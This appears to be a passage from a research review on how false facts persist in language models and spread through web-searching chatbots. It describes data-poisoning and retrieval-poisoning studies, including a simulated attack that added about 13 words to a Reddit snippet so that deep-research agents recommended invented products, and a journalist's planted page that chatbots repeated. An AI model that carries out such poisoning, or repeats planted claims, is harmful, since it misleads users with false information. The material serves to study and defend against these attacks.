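In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model retains false facts as training continues. They wrote five paragraph-length facts that contradict common knowledge, reworded each one 200 times and inserted the reworded versions while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions. With as few as ten insertions, the model still predicted some of a paragraph's key words 10,000 steps later.

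The model forgot paragraphs that contradicted common knowledge more slowly than it forgot scrambled versions of them or mundane paragraphs with the same key words. Established knowledge therefore doesn't seem to erase a conflicting memory on its own, at least when the later training text is about other things.

This effect is less durable than 10,000 steps suggests. Most of the experiments used two examples per step, so the later training contained only about 20,000 examples. If they averaged 200 tokens, the total was four million tokens, as many as in a single step of Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Chang and colleagues estimated that gains disappear after billions of tokens, so the two results are compatible. The test also measured how well the model could continue the inserted paragraphs, which is closer to reciting a claim than to accepting it.

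New facts can also affect answers to questions they have nothing to do with. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on 1,320 texts, one at a time. One of them associated joy with the colour vermilion, and afterwards a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion too. The paper calls this *priming* and measures it as the average of

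$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{key word})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{key word})}$$

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as colours. Priming was strongest when the model had initially given the key word a probability below about 0.001 in the new text, and the pattern was already clear after three presentations. Because the score is a ratio, it can be large while the word remains rare.

Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming by a median of 96% in one model and left its memory of the text largely intact. A developer could use this to stop a false claim from spreading to other answers, but the model would still remember the claim.

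### When answers and decisions disagree

The capital-city game gives the clearest evidence that a changed answer need not change what a model does with a fact. The table shows five of the eight models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on 1,000 statements per capital, including those whose picks of the false capital rose most and least. The result after true training stands before each arrow and the result after false training behind it:

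| Model | Direct tests won by the false capital | Game: false capital picked | Game: true capital picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

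*Believe It or Not* gives some evidence that repetitive training sentences explain part of the gap. When its documents were less varied, models still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it less in related tasks. The web rarely repeats a claim in a single sentence pattern, so real misinformation might affect models' decisions more than the capital statements did.

Counting only picks of the false capital also understates the harm. Gemma's correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. When some answers pointed to the true capital and others to the false one, the fixed rule could select a third city.

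At 500 statements per capital, a model could still answer correctly even though its decisions had changed. Two of the Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which the model switched from a correct pick to the false capital. In the other, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two models trained on true statements would have differed in this way on only about 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the other.

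In the cases that the smallest model still got right after false training, the correct capital was only 1.16 times as probable as the false one, measured per token, compared with about 100 million times after true training. In the cases it got wrong, the false capital was 1.35 times as probable as the correct one. A test that records only which capital is more probable would count these as opposite results, although false training left the model with almost no preference in either.

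After Tian and Rizoiu retrained the model on the truth, it again preferred the true capitals but played the game no better than chance. It picked the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards, so a lingering false belief does not explain the poor play. It answered "true" to about half of the questions, whether or not "true" was correct. On questions that had the same answer whichever of the two cities was the capital, it got 39.1% right, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model that had never seen the false statements. The retraining seems to have damaged its ability to answer this kind of question at all. In Llama and Gemma, similar retraining harmed decisions even without earlier training on false statements, so the result may reflect repeated narrow training as much as false belief.

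The bushfire posts show that different parts of a claim can also have separate effects. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts so that the number of people and the legal wording varied independently. When the posts said "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the model's answers asserted such arrests with the correct number, 24, and 66.7% did with the inflated number, 183. When the posts described charges over deliberately lit fires, none of the answers asserted arrests for arson, even with the inflated number. Correcting only the number would therefore not have removed the false claim.

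Models could also stop repeating the number in the posts, 183, while it still affected their decisions. The researchers asked models trained on the original posts how many people police had charged, then checked whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100. As training went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions. Those trained on neutral text made 68, so the false posts added to errors that were already common.

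"The model believes that Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore too vague to be true or false of these models. It describes how they complete a sentence, but it poorly predicts their choices in the game. *Believe It or Not* requires a belief to hold up across tasks and challenges, and by that standard the false cake temperature comes much closer to a belief than the false capital does. The retrained model's knowledge of the true capital also fails this standard, because the model names Paris but can't use that fact in the game. Someone who wants to know whether late training has corrupted a model that writes public briefings should therefore test the briefings, because the model's answer to the direct question, right or wrong, doesn't settle what they will contain.

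## Does the balance of sources protect a model that searches the web?

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim from a page it was never trained on. The 10,000 correct pages about Microsoft's founding then help only if some are among the few the search returns.

### From a question to an answer

The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks pages for each query, and the system takes the top results, either as full pages or as the snippets of about 25 words shown under each link. It may shorten this text before adding it to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from that text and its stored knowledge.

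Earlier research mostly studied systems that search a fixed collection of documents. *PoisonedRAG* showed that a few malicious texts there could make a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that this research assumes an attacker can add documents to the collection. Almost anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine may never return it.

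As a rough guide, the balance formula can be applied to the returned pages alone, with stored knowledge counted as $m$ extra correct pages:

$$p = \frac{F}{F + C + m}$$

Suppose a search returns five pages:

| What the five pages contain | Probability of the false answer, no stored knowledge | Same, if stored knowledge counts as two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one false | 20% | 14% |
| Two correct, three with the same false claim | 60% | 43% |
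| One false, four irrelevant | 100% | 33% |

In training, one false page against 10,000 correct ones would give the false answer a probability of 0.01%. When the model searches the web, a single false page in the top five results gives the false answer a probability of at least 14%. Publishing another 10,000 correct pages would not change that unless they pushed the false page out of the top five.

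So the ranking matters more than the number of pages on the web. If a search engine drew five pages at random from 10,000 correct and 250 false ones, at least one would be false about 12% of the time. Real rankings aren't random, so the chance could be much higher if a false page closely matches the question, or much lower if it is on an unknown site. Reliable pages can also be missing from the results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that websites that block Google's AI crawler appear significantly less often in the citations of AI search tools than in ordinary search results.

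### An invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fool a chatbot that searches the web. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website, which has few visitors. The article ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

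The page was only a day old, so the chatbots must have found it by searching, as they probably did with bixonimania. It also had no competing sources. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line, and nobody had any reason to write that Germain had *not* won. He expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree, but the hot-dog test can't confirm that.

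Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put her first, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. By then a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, and Germain thinks this gave his version the advantage, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. His explanation is only a guess about one failed attempt, but if he is right, exposing a falsehood can make it easier for a search engine to find.

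On 15 May 2026, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) says this clarified existing rules and introduced no new ones. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. That could keep a page like Germain's out of the top five. It seems less useful against one misleading comment on Reddit, since Google is unlikely to demote the whole site.

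### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied such comments by testing *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They asked three open systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users supply the content, most often Reddit, and the same pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic.

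For each system and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software extended its snippet with about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, leaving the real web unchanged.

| System | Reports for which the search returned the altered page | Share of those reports that named the invented product | Share of all reports that named it |
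|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 38 to 51%, which counts only reports for which the search returned the altered page. Across all reports, the range is 22 to 37%.

The rest of the text that the searches returned offered little protection, even though the added words typically made up only 0.1 to 3.1% of the total. But none of the other text contradicted the added words. A report can also name an invented restaurant without dropping a real one. One report on Mexican food in Austin still began with a well-known restaurant and recommended the fictitious Sol Azteca further down. Adding a name to a list is much easier than changing the year a model gives for Microsoft's founding, and the study did not test questions with a single correct answer.

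The topic made a large difference. When the altered page came up, STORM's reports always named an invented roadside-assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, no search returned the altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results. The balance of sources can therefore protect a model by affecting which pages rank highly. This protection was weaker in a separate test of 460 questions from online supplement communities, about substances with little reliable evidence behind them. In that test, 46 reports named a compound that does not exist.

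The researchers attacked neither ChatGPT nor Gemini, because they would have had to post false text on the real web. They only counted citations, and found that user-written pages supplied 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to deceive ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"), nevertheless presents the study as an attack on ChatGPT. The simulation assumes that a planted comment stays online long enough for a search engine to index it. Reddit told the press that it has long fought spam and coordinated campaigns.

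Blocking the main user-written sites would stop attacks through them. In Co-STORM, blocking them lowered the average quality score of the reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Filters for unnatural text did not work, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary comments.

### When the retrieved pages contradict each other

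If four pages give one year and the fifth gives another, a careful answer would mention the disagreement. Models rarely do this unless someone asks them to look for it. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, placed two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles, for example naming different people as the original singer of an invented band, and then asked 12 models for the name. GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials when the text was about 1,000 words long, and gave both names 13 times when it was 25,000 words long.

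The prompt's instruction to give only the full name discourages a longer reply, but models still missed most of the conflicts in a smaller test without that instruction. Models that can reason before answering also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. In an earlier study that Östling and Kurfalı cite, top models found about 60% of planted contradictions when asked to look for them.

The user usually sees only one answer, so it matters how the model picks it. Schuster and colleagues examined why repetition can outweigh a more reliable source. When two social media users gave the same description in separate tables, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's description. When a single table named both users as its source, the models went back to favouring the agency. Showing one user's table twice had almost the same effect as adding a second user. The models were evidently responding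 more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

A false press release on three of the five retrieved sites could therefore count three times. Before training, deduplication would usually reduce those copies to one document. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition, which helped but in most cases did not restore the original preference. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility worked better in the one small model they tried. All the facts were invented, so the models had no stored knowledge to check them against.

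### How often do chatbots repeat Pravda claims?

A network of sites that repeats claims few others cover could benefit from both weaknesses. The most disputed case is the Pravda network, whose pages have also reached Common Crawl. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false claims from the network and found that 33% of their answers repeated the claims. Critics replied that the questions targeted data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, and that chatbots repeat such claims far less often in ordinary use.

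Both could be right, because they concern different questions. Suppose that one question in 10,000 concerns a claim that appears almost only on Pravda sites, and that chatbots repeat the claim in 33% of their answers to such questions and in no other answers. Then about one answer in 30,000 would contain a Pravda claim. That is reassuring about chatbots in general, but 33% is the more relevant figure for someone who has just seen the claim on social media and asks a chatbot whether it is true.

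The 33% figure alone doesn't show whether the claims came from a search or from the model's weights. An auditor could check this by asking the same questions with search on and off and recording which pages each search returned. The auditor could also test the critics' explanation by comparing claims that other outlets have covered with claims they have ignored. If data voids are the cause, chatbots should repeat far fewer of the claims that independent reporting contradicts.

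Language could also affect the results. Most of the models Östling and Kurfalı tested passed over information in Russian more often than chance, and models tended to favour the language of the question. A Pravda page in English would avoid that disadvantage when someone asks in English, so the results of an audit in one language may not apply to another.

### When does stored knowledge win?

On familiar subjects, a false page also has to compete with what the model already knows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The prompt included one false sentence, such as a statement naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Well-known" and "obscure" are the top and bottom thirds of the subjects by Wikipedia page views,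 and the last column covers a smaller sample of 100 questions:

| Model | Well-known, false sentence alone | Well-known, after the model had given its own answer | Obscure, after the model had given its own answer | All subjects, when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
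| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |

When given only the false sentence, four of the five models almost always repeated it, even on well-known subjects. They repeated it less often when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation, and most of them repeated it less on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. Telling the models to use their own knowledge made the largest difference in Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

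Ignorance isn't the main reason the models adopted false answers. They often had no correct answer to defend, since even GPT-5.5 got only 62% of the questions right without the false sentence. But in another version of the test, where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time on questions it had originally got right.

These rates give a rough estimate of $m$, the number of correct pages equivalent to the model's stored knowledge. With one false page and no correct ones, the formula is $p = 1/(1+m)$. For GPT-5.5 on well-known subjects, $m$ is about 0.01 when the false sentence stands alone, 0.4 after the model has given its own answer, and 32 when the prompt tells it to use its own knowledge. The last figure rests on a single false answer in 33, so it could easily be half or twice as large. Still, the same stored knowledge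 can have almost no effect or outweigh many pages, depending on the prompt.

A search usually returns more than one sentence, however, and a lone statement just before a question strongly suggests that the model should use it. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models that saw several conflicting passages preferred the one that agreed with their stored knowledge. If that holds for current chatbots, knowing that Microsoft began in 1975 would help a model choose between a correct page and a false one, even if it offers little protection against a false page alone. Irrelevant pages may weaken this protection. In another study that Jeripity Venkata cites, models disregarded their stored answer in more than 60% of cases after reading a passage, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question.

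Older experiments produced very different results on how often models keep a stored answer when given false text. Models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment, but accepted the false text about 96% of the time in one from 2024. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text. The first study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while the second used fluent passages written for the purpose. The new experiment did not test this explanation. The two studies also used different models, which can affect the results. Du and colleagues found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less likely to accept a false statement in the prompt.

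It is also hard to make a model resist false documents by changing its internal workings. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier research on components that seem to make a model rely on either its stored knowledge or the prompt. Some of these components switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting one component may not reliably steer the model.

Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge is simpler, but it would make the model reject correct pages about anything that has changed since its training. If a country has a new prime minister, for example, the model would keep its outdated answer. Models may already resist such corrections too much. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt was less likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or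 are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted their resistance better than its popularity did.
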